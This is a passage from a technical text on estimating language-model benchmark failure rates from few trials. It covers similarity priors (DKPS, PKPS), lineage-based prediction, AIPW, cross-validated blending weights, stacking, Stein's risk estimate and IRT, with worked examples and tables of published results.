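DKPS requires every model to have answered the same questions, but public records rarely meet this requirement. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined Every Eval Ever, a community collection covering 165 models and 36 benchmarks. Only 15% of possible model-benchmark combinations had results, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common. Their method, the Product Kernel Perspective Space (PKPS), compares answers to similar questions as well as to identical ones.

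PKPS embeds the questions as well as the answers. Let uⱼ be the vector of question j, and x(i, j) the vector of model i's answer to it. The affinity between models i and i′ is

A(i, i′) = Σⱼ Σₗ k_Q(uⱼ, uₗ) · k_R(x(i, j), x(i′, l)) / Σⱼ Σₗ k_Q(uⱼ, uₗ)

where j runs over the questions that model i answered and l over those that model i′ answered. The function k_Q measures how similar two questions are. It equals 1 for identical questions and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The function k_R measures how similar two answers are. The affinity is thus an average similarity of answers in which answers to similar questions count most.

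Suppose one model has answered a question about contract law, and another has answered a similar question and an unrelated one. The question similarities are 0.8 and 0.1, and the answer similarities are 0.9 and 0.2. The affinity is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.82, while a plain average of the answer similarities would be 0.55. The squared distance between models i and i′ is A(i, i) + A(i′, i′) − 2A(i, i′), where A is the affinity. Multidimensional scaling and regression then follow as in DKPS.

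A width parameter, σ, controls how quickly k_Q falls as questions become less similar. When σ is near zero, only identical questions count and PKPS reduces to DKPS. The evaluator selects σ by cross-validation. In the PKPS experiments, Helm and colleagues replaced each multiple-choice letter with the text of its option before embedding it, because option B on one question is unrelated to option B on another.

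Poor overlap between the models' questions has a price. Let κ be the average question similarity for the pair of models whose questions overlap least. If every model has answered at least m questions, the largest position error is, with high probability, at most proportional to

n / (κ² √m)

apart from a logarithmic factor and terms that depend on the eigenvalues. Halving κ makes this bound four times as large, and offsetting that takes 16 times as many questions. The actual loss may be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case. Widening σ raises κ, but it also brings in comparisons between questions that have little to do with each other.

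A second theorem shows that, with enough reference models and nearest-neighbour regression in both methods, PKPS has an MSE no higher than DKPS's, whatever share of questions the models have in common. This holds because the cross-validation includes a width of zero, which is DKPS itself, and selects another width only if the estimated improvement exceeds the margin of error. When no two models share a question, DKPS can do no better than predict the average score. PKPS then improves on it by up to the amount of score variance that its map explains, which is zero if the answers carry no information about the score. In simulations where each model answered four questions per task, DKPS was less accurate than the direct estimate when the models shared no questions, but matched PKPS when they shared one.

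The proof assumes that the questions a model has answered are a random subset of each benchmark. The PKPS paper points out that in practice results are not missing at random, because whether a model has results for a benchmark depends on its developer, its release date and the score people expect. A developer who publishes only flattering results would bias the reference set.

PKPS can also predict the target's score on a benchmark it has never attempted, using the target's answers to other benchmarks. The computation costs little compared with running new trials. For one of the two test suites, embedding about 38,000 questions and answers took 13 minutes and cost less than $2.

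### Predicting from ancestry

Ancestry can be used to measure similarity without any answers from the target, because fine-tuned and merged models tend to keep their parents' abilities. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of using ancestry to predict models' results, with data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models.

Their simpler method, lineage averaging, predicts a model's result on each question by averaging the results of its close relatives. If only one of a merged model's two parents solves a question, the method predicts a 50% chance that the merged model solves it.

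Lineage-regularized matrix factorization instead learns a vector of hidden traits for each model and each question. It multiplies the two vectors together and converts the product into a probability that the model solves the question. Training fits the vectors to the known results while keeping down a penalty proportional to

Σ ‖aᵤ − aᵥ‖²

where aᵤ and aᵥ are the vectors of models u and v, and the sum covers all pairs in which one model derives directly from the other. This pulls relatives together without forcing them to be identical. A similar penalty links questions with similar wording. A new model without any results takes its traits from its relatives.

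Tamura and colleagues measured how well predicted scores correlated with actual ones, first for 18 models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B and then for 200 models of all kinds. They also tested a neural network that received each model's architecture, size and type instead of its ancestry.

| Method | Qwen 2.5-7B family | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage averaging | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Lineage-regularized matrix factorization | 0.719 | 0.579 |
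| Neural network without ancestry | 0.460 | 0.256 |

Lineage averaging probably does worse within the family because models with the same base share many ancestors and so get similar predictions. Across all models, parents differ much more. But the family results are imprecise, since with 18 test models a correlation of 0.367 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.7.

How much a model inherits also depends on the skill. Within the Qwen family, lineage averaging scored 0.612 on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, compared with 0.208 for matrix factorization. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, lineage averaging scored 0.175 and matrix factorization 0.702. Tamura and colleagues infer that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following a great deal and specialized knowledge much less. Lineage averaging predicts that a new model will perform like its parents, so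 it is a poor way to check whether fine-tuning has damaged the model.

These correlations do not measure the size of the prediction errors. A method that put every failure rate 10 percentage points too low would correlate perfectly with the truth, but its MSE, the B in the blending formula, would be 0.01. That is almost three times the MSE of the direct estimate in the example with 25 trials. Ancestry has one advantage over DKPS for blending, which is that it can make a prediction before the target's first trial, and such a prediction has a c of zero.

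Ancestry doesn't help with a new architecture that has no recorded parents. About 40% of the models in the collection were base models or had incomplete records. Both methods also treat every link alike, whether a developer retrained the model heavily or barely changed it.

### Where similarity misleads

Prediction errors vary a good deal between models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports an experiment that hid half of each model's benchmark scores and predicted them from the rest of the score table. The median error was 7.6% of the true score for a typical model and below 15% for 74 of the 84 models.

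The measured loss of accuracy is small when the target model's family is absent from the reference set. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predicted full-benchmark scores from 10% of the questions, using 30 reference models. Their method selects questions that are informative about the total score without duplicating one another, then fits a regression to the reference models' marks on them. The table gives the root MSE in percentage points. The last column is for augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which corrects its predictions with the target's own results.

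| Relation of targets to reference models | Regression | Direct estimate | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar mix of models | 1.93 | 3.54 | 3.02 |
| Target's family absent | 1.92 | 3.34 | 3.06 |
| Targets in the top 30%, references from the bottom 70% | 8.58 | 3.84 | 3.52 |
| Targets in the top 30%, references from the bottom 50% | 11.36 | 3.82 | 3.57 |

Removing the target's family made almost no difference to the regression, presumably because models of similar ability from other developers remained. The test covered only five families and six of the seven benchmarks used in the other rows.

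A target stronger than all the reference models is a much bigger problem. When the references came from the bottom half, the regression's error was nearly six times as large as with a similar mix of models, and about three times that of the direct estimate. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, had already found this pattern across 19 benchmarks, with up to 50 questions per target. When targets and references came from the same mix of models, a regression on randomly chosen questions had an error 37% lower than the direct estimate. When the targets were the strongest models, none of the previously published methods consistently beat the direct estimate. The prediction methods' errors also grew as the target's results became less similar to the references', while the direct estimate's error did not depend on similarity.

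Nearest-neighbour prediction cannot give a failure rate below that of the best reference model, so it overstates the failure rate of any target model that beats all the references. Linear regression can predict rates outside the references' range, but only by assuming that the trend among weaker models continues. Questions that every reference model fails do not help, because the reference results cannot show which other results go with solving those questions.

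Strong reference models are therefore especially valuable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts capabilities by having models judge one another's work in pairs, and found that removing the stronger references harmed its predictions much more than removing the weaker ones. Weaker models can still be informative. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), language models forecast from a model's training data whether it would become misaligned. When they also saw how weaker models had turned out after fine-tuning on the same data, their AUC rose from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76. AUC measures how well forecasts rank cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Forecasts that rank cases well can still give inaccurate failure rates.

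AIPW avoids lasting bias by using the reference models only to adjust the direct estimate. It trains a regression on the sampled questions to predict the target's result on each question from the reference models' results. It then compares the average prediction for the questions the target has not answered with the average prediction for those it has:

estimate = direct estimate + (share of questions not asked) × (average prediction for unasked questions − average prediction for asked questions)

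Suppose the target fails 30% of the questions in a random tenth of the benchmark, and the regression predicts failure rates of 28% for those questions and 24% for the rest. The sample was apparently harder than average, so the estimate falls to 30 + 0.9 × (24 − 28), or 26.4%. If the predictions are all too high by the same amount, the error cancels in the subtraction. AIPW is a consistent estimator, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues it was reliably more accurate than the direct estimate, even for the strongest targets. The gains were modest, though, and shrank as the targets outperformed the reference models by wider margins.

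Bias can also arise when answers look alike but differ in correctness. A sentence-embedding model may give similar vectors to "The integral equals 12" and "The integral equals −12" because the wording is almost the same, while two correct solutions in different styles may lie further apart. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024), an earlier paper on DKPS, warns that its theorems are hard to interpret for traits that do not depend on average differences between models' answers. Its example uses 550 versions of one language model, each with a different fixed text in its prompt, and predicts how likely each is to say that R. A. Fisher, a statistician who also promoted eugenics, was great. The map clearly separates the versions given texts about statistics from those given texts about eugenics. This example suits the method well because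 the two kinds of text change the answers in different ways, whereas a sign error at the end of a long calculation changes an answer's wording much less.

Marking the answers supplies some of the missing information. When Helm and colleagues added an ability score computed from the target's marked answers to the DKPS regression, the blended estimate improved most on MATH, at 64 questions per target. Models can also be compared directly by which questions they fail. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) sorted 1,253 difficult questions into 25 groups, mainly by which of 18 models had failed them, and then predicted in which groups a held-out model would fail more than half the questions. Copying the most similar model gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of all the other models. This kind of comparison requires records with few gaps. More than half of the pass/fail entries were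 missing, and Saban filled them with each model's average. With the five most similar models instead of one, the AUC was at least 0.947 for each of the six models with complete results, but 0.51 for Yi-34B, an older model with sparse results.

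## Choosing the mixing weight by cross-validation

The best weight on the direct estimate, w* = B / (B + v), depends on B, the prior's mean squared error. The evaluator can learn very little about B from a few trials of the target model, but can measure how well the same kind of prior worked for models with known failure rates. In cross-validation, the evaluator treats each fully tested reference model as if it were new and picks the weight that would have worked best across all of them.

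### Treating tested models as new

Suppose the evaluator can run m trials of the target. For each reference model, the evaluator draws m of the model's saved results at random and computes a direct estimate D from them. The evaluator then builds a similarity prior S from the other reference models and looks up the model's known failure rate p. This requires no new trials. If the prior uses the target's own responses, as in DKPS, S must use the same m results as D, so that the two estimates share as much data as they will for the target.

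The blend can be written as S + w(D − S), and it misses p by w(D − S) − (p − S). The sum of squared errors over the reference models is

Σ [w(D − S) − (p − S)]²

Its slope with respect to w is 2Σ(D − S)[w(D − S) − (p − S)], which is zero at

w = Σ(D − S)(p − S) / Σ(D − S)²

This is the slope of a regression line through the origin. It estimates the average share of the gap between the prior and the direct estimate that comes from real error in the prior. The evaluator sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

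The table shows four reference models with 20 results drawn for each.

| Reference model | Known rate p | Direct estimate D | Prior S | D − S | p − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The products of the last two columns add up to 0.0056 and the squares of D − S to 0.0281, so w is about 0.20. The summed squared error is 0.0250 for the direct estimates, 0.0081 for the priors and 0.0070 for the blends. The blend is closer to the known rate than the prior is for models 2, 3 and 4, but not for model 1, whose sample contained twice as many failures as expected from its known rate.

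The rule also works when the two estimates share trials. On average, each term in the numerator equals B − c and each term in the denominator equals B + v − 2c, where c is the expected product of the two estimates' errors. The ratio of these two averages is the best weight for overlapping estimates, and the evaluator does not need to calculate c.

A single draw of 20 results depends partly on luck, so the evaluator can repeat the draw many times and average the sums, although this does not make up for having only four models. If the prior doesn't depend on the draw, the evaluator can calculate the average directly. The numerator is then the priors' summed squared error, 0.0081. The denominator is 0.0081 plus the sum of the four sampling variances, 0.0254, which gives a weight of 0.24.

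### A new weight for each budget

The evaluator has to repeat the calculation whenever the number of trials changes, because the direct estimate's variance changes with it. With the same four priors at every number of trials, the average weight is 0.07 for 5 trials, 0.24 for 20, 0.56 for 80 and 0.84 for 320. A DKPS prior, however, improves as the target answers more questions, so the evaluator cannot work out its mixing weight from the weight at another number of trials.

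The best weight also depends on the task. Helm and colleagues tried fixed weights of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 in their DKPS experiments. On MATH, the best weight was 0.1 with two questions, 0.5 with four and 0.8 with 16. On LegalBench, 0.1 was still the best with 16 questions, because the prior remained more accurate there than the direct estimate.

### Stacking three or more predictors

An evaluator may have several priors, for instance one from similar responses and another from ancestry. Stacking applies the same idea to any number of predictors. *Ensemble Prediction via Covariate-dependent Stacking* (2024) credits the method to Wolpert in 1992 and to Breiman and to LeBlanc and Tibshirani in 1996. With two priors, S₁ and S₂, the evaluator chooses the weights that minimize

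Σ (p − w₀D − w₁S₁ − w₂S₂)²

over the held-out reference models. *pystacked* (2022), which describes a stacking package for the statistics program Stata, requires by default that no weight be negative and that the weights add up to one. With one direct estimate and one prior, this gives the same w as before.

Each prediction used to choose the weight has to come from a fit that excluded the model it predicts. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (2023) notes that choosing weights by training error would put all the weight on the most complex predictor, which is why Breiman used cross-validation errors. Even then, unconstrained weights often overfit. Breiman argued that non-negative weights that sum to one work well because they keep the blend between the lowest and highest predictions, although he found that requiring them to sum to one made little difference.

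Adding a third predictor to the four-model example shows how badly a regression with unlimited weights can fail. Let the third predictor be the average of the other models' failure rates, which is 18.3% for model 1, 11.7% for model 2, 20% for model 3 and 15% for model 4. These averages are low where the known rate is high, because removing a model with a high failure rate lowers the average of the rest. A regression with an intercept and no limits on its weights can therefore fit the rule "65% minus three times the average", which reproduces all four known rates. For a new target, the average covers all four models and equals 16.25%, so the rule gives every new target the same prediction, 16.25%. With non-negative weights that add up to one, the average gets zero weight, and D and S keep 0.20 and 0.80.

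An evaluator could instead use only the predictor with the lowest cross-validated error, which *pystacked* calls the "winner-takes-all" approach. In the example, this would select the prior and discard the target's trials. Stacking can use every predictor, but it has to estimate each extra weight from the same few reference models.

### Errors that spoil the weight

Close relatives in the reference set make a prior look better than it is. Developers often release several versions of a model, and if the evaluator holds out only one, the prior can be based largely on the others. Cross-validation then puts too little weight on the direct estimate for a target from a new developer. In leave-one-family-out cross-validation, the evaluator holds out the whole family at once, which leaves fewer independent tests than there are models. The 95 models in the DKPS experiments came from 20 families, and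 three of those (Google, Meta and Anthropic) supplied 36 of them.

Grouping models by developer can miss related models, since companies also fine-tune each other's models. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 from records of earlier models, which included neither phi-4 nor any model fine-tuned from it.

Removing whole families can also be too strict. A developer testing a fine-tune of its own model usually has results for the parent model. The real prior will use those results, but leave-one-family-out cross-validation removes each held-out model's relatives, so it gives the direct estimate too much weight. Helm and colleagues describe their error figures as conservative for this reason. Leave-one-model-out suits this kind of target better because it keeps those relatives in the reference set.

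The "known" failure rates are exact if the evaluator wants the rate on one fixed benchmark and every reference model has answered all of it. If the evaluator wants the rate on the wider set of similar questions, they are only noisy estimates. Suppose a reference model has a true rate of 10% and a record of 100 trials, and the prior is off by four percentage points. If the evaluator draws 25 of the 100 results for D and uses all 100 for p, the two numbers share some of the same chance errors. D then appears more accurate than it is, and the weight on D averages 0.48 instead of the correct 0.31. Computing p from the other 75 results removes this bias. The remaining noise in p makes the weight less precise but doesn't bias it, though it inflates the measured error of every estimate.

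With few reference models, the weight depends heavily on which ones the evaluator has. Dropping one model from the example changes w from 0.20 to between 0.12 (without model 2) and 0.33 (without model 1). Choosing the wrong w within this range does little harm, because the summed squared error over the four models stays below 0.0076 throughout. Holding out models also leaves fewer to build the prior from, so the priors in the test are usually somewhat worse than the final one, which pushes w up.

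An evaluator who chooses the weight and measures the blend's error on the same models will underestimate that error. In the example, blending seemed to reduce the summed squared error from 0.0081 with the prior alone to 0.0070. For a fairer test, the evaluator can predict each model's failure rate with a weight fitted to the other three models. The blend's error is then 0.0084, slightly worse than the prior's, so these four models give no evidence that blending helps. A stricter test would also rebuild the other three models' priors without data from the model being predicted.

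Helm and colleagues follow this principle in their PKPS experiments, choosing each family's weight from 21 values using only the other families' scores. At every budget, this method was at least as accurate as the alternative they tried, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance. With one question per task, inverse-variance weighting had an average error 0.7 percentage points higher on one suite of benchmarks and 1.2 points higher on the other.

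Even careful cross-validation only shows how well the prior works for models like the references. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao measured the errors of their regression and of the direct estimate. If the two errors are independent, the best weight on the direct estimate is 0.23 when targets and references come from a similar mix of models, but 0.90 when strong targets are predicted from the weaker half. Using 0.23 for the strong targets would give a root MSE of about 8.8 points, more than twice that of the direct estimate. To check for this problem in advance, an evaluator can hold out the strongest or newest reference models together and see whether the best weight rises sharply.

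### Stein's unbiased risk estimate

Cross-validation on reference models requires known failure rates. An evaluator who has only a few trials on each of many models or topics can estimate a blend's MSE without them, using Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), which Charles Stein published in 1981.

If the errors of D and S are unrelated, the expected value of (D − S)² is B + v. Subtracting v from the observed (D − S)² therefore gives an unbiased estimate of B. Putting this into the blend's MSE, w²v + (1 − w)²B, gives

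estimated MSE = (2w − 1)v + (1 − w)²(D − S)²

The evaluator adds this up over all cases and picks the w with the lowest total:

w = 1 − Σv / Σ(D − S)²

or 0 if the result is negative. The direct estimate gets more weight when the two estimates differ by more than sampling noise can explain. The James–Stein formula has almost the same form, with the group average as the prior.

This estimate of B is too noisy to be useful with one case, or even with four. In the example, (D − S)² adds up to 0.0281 and the true sampling variances add up to 0.0254, which gives a weight of 0.10. The evaluator doesn't know the true variances and has to estimate them from the samples. Those estimates add up to 0.0279, which lowers the weight to 0.01. The total is too high because models 1 and 4 had higher failure rates in their samples than their known rates. Cross-validation on the same models gave a weight of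 0.20.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, extended the method to direct estimates and priors with correlated errors. Their version adds 2(1 − w)c to the estimated MSE for each case, where c is the covariance of the two estimates. They also replace B with a single number, ω, which they search for, and give each case the weight ω / (ω + v), so cases with noisier direct estimates rely more on the prior. They proved that as the number of cases grows, the MSE approaches the lowest that any choice of ω could achieve. The method does not assume that errors follow a bell curve, but the proof treats the variances and covariances as known, and in practice they estimate them from the samples.

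They tested this in a simulation with 200 cases, each with 20 labelled and 80 unlabelled data points. The priors were the average predictions of a machine-learning model. The direct estimate was unbiased and, like AIPW, already used the predictions to reduce its variance. The table shows the MSE in thousandths.

| Estimate | Accurate predictions | Flawed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sample average | 3.14 | 3.14 |
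| Average prediction alone | 0.27 | 34.34 |
| Unbiased estimate using predictions | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| Blend with weights from the risk estimate | 0.27 | 2.50 |

The blend gave the predictions almost all the weight when they were good and little weight when they were bad. It was more accurate on average, but not in every case. On a set of Amazon reviews, it was closer to the truth than the plain sample average for 71% of cases with a basic language model and 81% with a fine-tuned one.

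The weight that minimizes the estimated MSE may not minimize the true MSE. As *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (2026) notes, the MSE estimate is unbiased for a weight fixed in advance, but a weight chosen from the data depends on the same noise as the estimate.

### Comparing estimators without known rates

Evaluators often report a separate failure rate for each domain, such as a topic or task type, but have only one sample to estimate them all. They can use each domain's direct estimate or a smoothed estimate, which pulls the domains towards a shared prediction. Kawano and colleagues' prediction-powered smoothing is one smoothing method. To choose between direct and smoothed estimates, the evaluator needs to know their errors, but the true rates are unknown.

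Design-based cross-validation uses the sample to compare the estimators. The evaluator randomly splits each domain's trials into, say, five folds, fits every candidate estimator to four of them, and compares the results with the direct estimate from the fifth. The evaluator repeats this for each fold and averages the squared differences.

This simple score is too high because the fifth fold gives only a noisy estimate of the truth. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, developed an adjusted score that subtracts the variation between folds and corrects for the link between each fold and the fit to the other folds. The adjusted score is still biased towards estimators that follow the sample closely. If the whole sample contains too many failures by chance, so do the folds on average, and comparing them with one another cannot reveal the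 excess.

An example shows the size of both biases. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time in a domain, and we have 100 independent trials split into five folds of 20. The two candidates are a fixed prior that is off by three percentage points and the direct estimate, which has a standard error of 3.4 points when it uses 80 trials. The table shows the square roots of the expected scores, in percentage points.

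| | Fixed prior | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True error with 80 trials | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Simple cross-validation score | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Adjusted score | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Debiased score | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The simple score ranks the two correctly but more than doubles both errors. The adjusted score reverses the ranking. Kawano and colleagues derived the debiased score in the last row, which corrects the adjusted score as follows:

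debiased score = adjusted score − d + 2 × (covariance of the candidate with the direct estimate)

Here d is the variance of the direct estimate from the full sample. The covariance is d for the direct estimate, zero for a fixed prior, and wd for a blend that gives a fixed weight w to the direct estimate and the rest to a fixed prior. The adjusted score is therefore too low by d for the direct estimate and too high by d for the fixed prior. The correction is approximate for more complicated estimators, because it assumes that the fits to four folds centre on the fit to the full sample.

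Dong and Li calculated an upper limit for the remaining bias and chose a model only if the scores differed by more than that limit. In the example, the adjusted scores differ by 0.0016 before taking square roots, and the limit is 0.0025, so their method would correctly choose neither model. They tested it on 50 simulated surveys of women's literacy in Zambia's ten provinces. It always chose a standard model over one that pulled the provinces' estimates much too close together, and never chose between two models with similar errors.

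Cross-validation that left out a whole province at a time gave the worse model the better score in all 50 surveys. That procedure tests how well a model predicts a province without any data from it, and a model that largely ignores local data predicts almost as well when those data are missing. An evaluator could make the same mistake when choosing a mixing weight. To avoid it, the evaluator has to remove each held-out reference model from the prior but still give the blend that model's m trials, because the target will have trials too.

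Kawano and colleagues tested the debiased score on PRISM, the collection of conversations with user ratings, treating its 68,371 rated replies as the full population. They divided the replies into 63 domains by language model and conversation type. They then drew a tenth of the ratings at random, about 108 per domain, and chose among seven estimators of average satisfaction, repeating this with 100 samples. They also tried splitting the same number of ratings between two independent samples, one to fit the estimators and one to score them. Rank correlation measures how well the scores ordered the seven estimators, where 1 means a perfect order.

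| Method | True error of chosen estimator (points out of 100) | Rank correlation | Reported error ÷ true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased score | 1.54 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Simple cross-validation | 1.53 | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| Two samples, split 50/50 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 2.59 |
| Two samples, split 80/20 | 1.68 | 0.62 | 3.54 |

All four methods chose well among the seven estimators, the best of which had a true error of 1.53 points, compared with 2.51 for the direct estimate. Simple cross-validation chose as well as the debiased score did, probably because noise in the held-out folds adds a similar amount to every candidate's score. Dong and Li's method did not select between any two of the estimators.

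The debiased score was much better at predicting the chosen estimator's error, overstating it by 7% on average. With twice as many ratings, it overstated the error by 11%, while the estimate from simple cross-validation was 3.67 times the true error. An evaluator needs an accurate error estimate to decide whether more trials are necessary. The debiased score can still be well off for any one sample. In the single sample that Kawano and colleagues describe in detail, it put the error at 1.09 points, although the chosen estimator's true error across the 100 samples was 1.53.

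These results come from one data set of satisfaction ratings with about a hundred ratings per domain. An evaluator with 20 trials per domain would have only four in each fold, so the score would be reliable only if it were averaged over many domains. For a single target with 20 trials, it is still better to choose the weight using the records of other models.

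## Measured gains from blending on public benchmarks

An evaluator can check a blend by applying it to models whose full results are known. Helm and colleagues tested two blends built on DKPS this way, which they call ensembles, and a second study from the same group tested one built on PKPS. With few questions per model, all three were more accurate on average than the direct estimate. On one task, the direct estimate overtook the blend as the number of questions grew, mainly because of how the blend chose its mixing weight.

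### The DKPS ensembles

For each set size m, Helm and colleagues drew 1,024 random sets of m questions from each of four HELM-Lite tasks. They ran leave-one-family-out tests using a DKPS map with eight axes, and compared the predictions with each model's score on the full task. The full tasks have 437 questions for MATH, 678 for translation, 1,000 for MedQA and 2,047 for LegalBench.

The first blend, Ens(DKPS), averages the direct estimate and the DKPS prediction, giving the direct estimate a weight of m/M, the share of the task's questions that the target has answered. The second, Ens(DKPS+IRT), uses the same weights but adds a measure of the target's ability to the regression that produces the prediction. This measure comes from item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that separates a test-taker's ability from the questions' difficulty.

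The simplest version of IRT, the Rasch model, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

which is one half when ability equals difficulty. The reference models' marks determine the difficulties. The evaluator then looks for the θ that makes the target's own marks most likely, which is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number.

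Suppose half the questions in a benchmark have a difficulty of −1 and half have a difficulty of 1. The evaluator happens to draw four hard ones, and the target gets two right. Its estimated ability is 1, so it should answer 50% of the hard questions and 88% of the easy ones correctly. IRT therefore predicts a failure rate of 31% for the whole benchmark, while the direct estimate is 50%.

Estimating θ requires both right and wrong answers, because if every answer is right, a higher θ always fits better. A single question can't provide both. This probably explains why, with one question on LegalBench, IRT alone had an average error of 39.9 points, not much better than the direct estimate's 46.2.

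Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used IRT to shorten tests of language models. They report that 100 well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a model's score accurately on MMLU, a test with about 14,000. Their basic estimator, p-IRT, uses the model's actual results on the questions asked and its predicted chance of a correct answer on each of the others.

The table gives the average absolute errors in percentage points for the three pass/fail tasks.

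| Task | Questions | Direct estimate | IRT alone | DKPS alone | Ens(DKPS) | Ens(DKPS+IRT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 4 | 19.6 | 17.1 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| LegalBench | 16 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| LegalBench | 64 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| MedQA | 4 | 17.7 | 15.5 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| MedQA | 16 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| MedQA | 64 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
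| MATH | 4 | 16.7 | 13.9 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| MATH | 16 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| MATH | 64 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

With four LegalBench questions, Ens(DKPS) has about a third of the direct estimate's error. The direct estimate would need roughly 32 questions to do as well. Much of this gain requires no answers from the target, since the plain average of the reference models has an error of only 9.3 points. Adding the four answers reduces that to 6.8. Four answers help far more on MATH, where they reduce the error from 23.4 points to 10.5.

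Helm and colleagues say their methods can cut the number of questions needed more than tenfold. With one legal question, the blended estimate does have an error of only 9.0 points, which the direct estimate would need about 18 questions to match, but the reference average's error is just 0.3 points higher.

Blending contributes very little to these results. With four questions, the m/M rule gives the direct estimate a weight of 0.002 on LegalBench and 0.009 on MATH, so Ens(DKPS) is almost identical to DKPS alone. The gains at small budgets therefore show that the similarity prior is good, but they provide little evidence about whether averaging it with the direct estimate helps.

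On the translation task, Ens(DKPS) reduced the error in the average BLEU score from 0.075 to 0.027 with four sentences. IRT alone had an error of 0.175, presumably because the Rasch model is designed for right-or-wrong marks.

### Why the direct estimate wins on MATH

With 64 MATH questions, the direct estimate is more accurate than either ensemble, but the m/M rule gives it a weight of only 0.15. If the errors of DKPS and the direct estimate are unrelated and the average absolute errors are proportional to the root MSEs, the best weight for the direct estimate is 7.0² / (7.0² + 3.9²), or 0.76. The blend's error would then be about 3.4 points. The m/M rule gives the direct estimate that much weight only after the target has answered more than 330 of the 437 questions.

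The rule uses the actual marks for the questions asked and the predicted failure rate for the rest. This makes sense if the prediction already reflects all the information in the marks about the unasked questions. In p-IRT it largely does, because the ability estimate comes from those marks. DKPS uses only the content of the answers, so under this rule the 64 marks affect the estimate for the 64 questions asked but not for the other 373.

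Adding the ability score to the regression reintroduces the marks, which lowers the blend's error from 6.1 to 4.2 points. But IRT alone does better than both ensembles on MATH with 16 or 64 questions.

Helm and colleagues tested several fixed weights, in runs whose errors differ somewhat from those in the table. With 16 MATH questions, the best weight (0.8) gave an error of 5.7 points, compared with 6.5 for the direct estimate and 9.0 for DKPS alone. A blend can therefore be more accurate than either of its parts on MATH if the weight is right. However, the best weight here was identified from the results themselves, and an evaluator would have to find it by cross-validation.

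### The PKPS ensemble

In the PKPS study, Helm and colleagues chose the weights by cross-validation, using one weight per held-out family for all tasks. Their ensemble combines the direct estimate with the PKPS prediction and leaves out IRT.

The experiments used two suites of benchmarks. The first divides the four HELM-Lite tasks into 18 smaller ones and covers 93 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The second has 16 tasks from the Every Eval Ever collection and covers 45 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered its own random selection of questions, so two models rarely had many questions in common. The prediction came from the target model's five nearest neighbours on the map.

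The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points, with BLEU scores multiplied by 100. The last row is calculated from the errors of the direct estimate and PKPS, using the formula for the best possible blend of two estimates with unrelated errors. This calculation again treats absolute errors as proportional to root MSEs.

| Method | HELM, 1 question per task | HELM, 8 | Every Eval Ever, 1 | Every Eval Ever, 8 |
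|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| IRT | 34.8 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| DKPS | 17.1 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| PKPS | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Best blend in theory | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 4.8 |

These results are better evidence for blending than the DKPS results. With eight questions per task on the HELM suite, the prior is less accurate than the direct estimate, but the ensemble's error is 21% lower than the direct estimate's. On the second suite, the ensemble's error is 38% lower. With one question per task, the ensemble is only slightly better than PKPS alone because the direct estimate is too noisy to add much.

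The m/M rule would have lost most of the gain. Tasks in the HELM suite have between 30 and 120 questions after the study's size cap, so with eight sampled questions the rule would give the direct estimate an average weight of about 0.1. By the same calculation as in the table, the blend's error would be close to 10 points instead of 7.3.

The ensemble comes within 0.3 points of the theoretical figure in every column. This suggests that the errors of PKPS and the direct estimate are almost unrelated, even though both use the target's answers. A likely reason is that all 144 of those answers, eight on each of 18 tasks, help to place the target on the map, while the direct estimate for any one task uses only eight of them.

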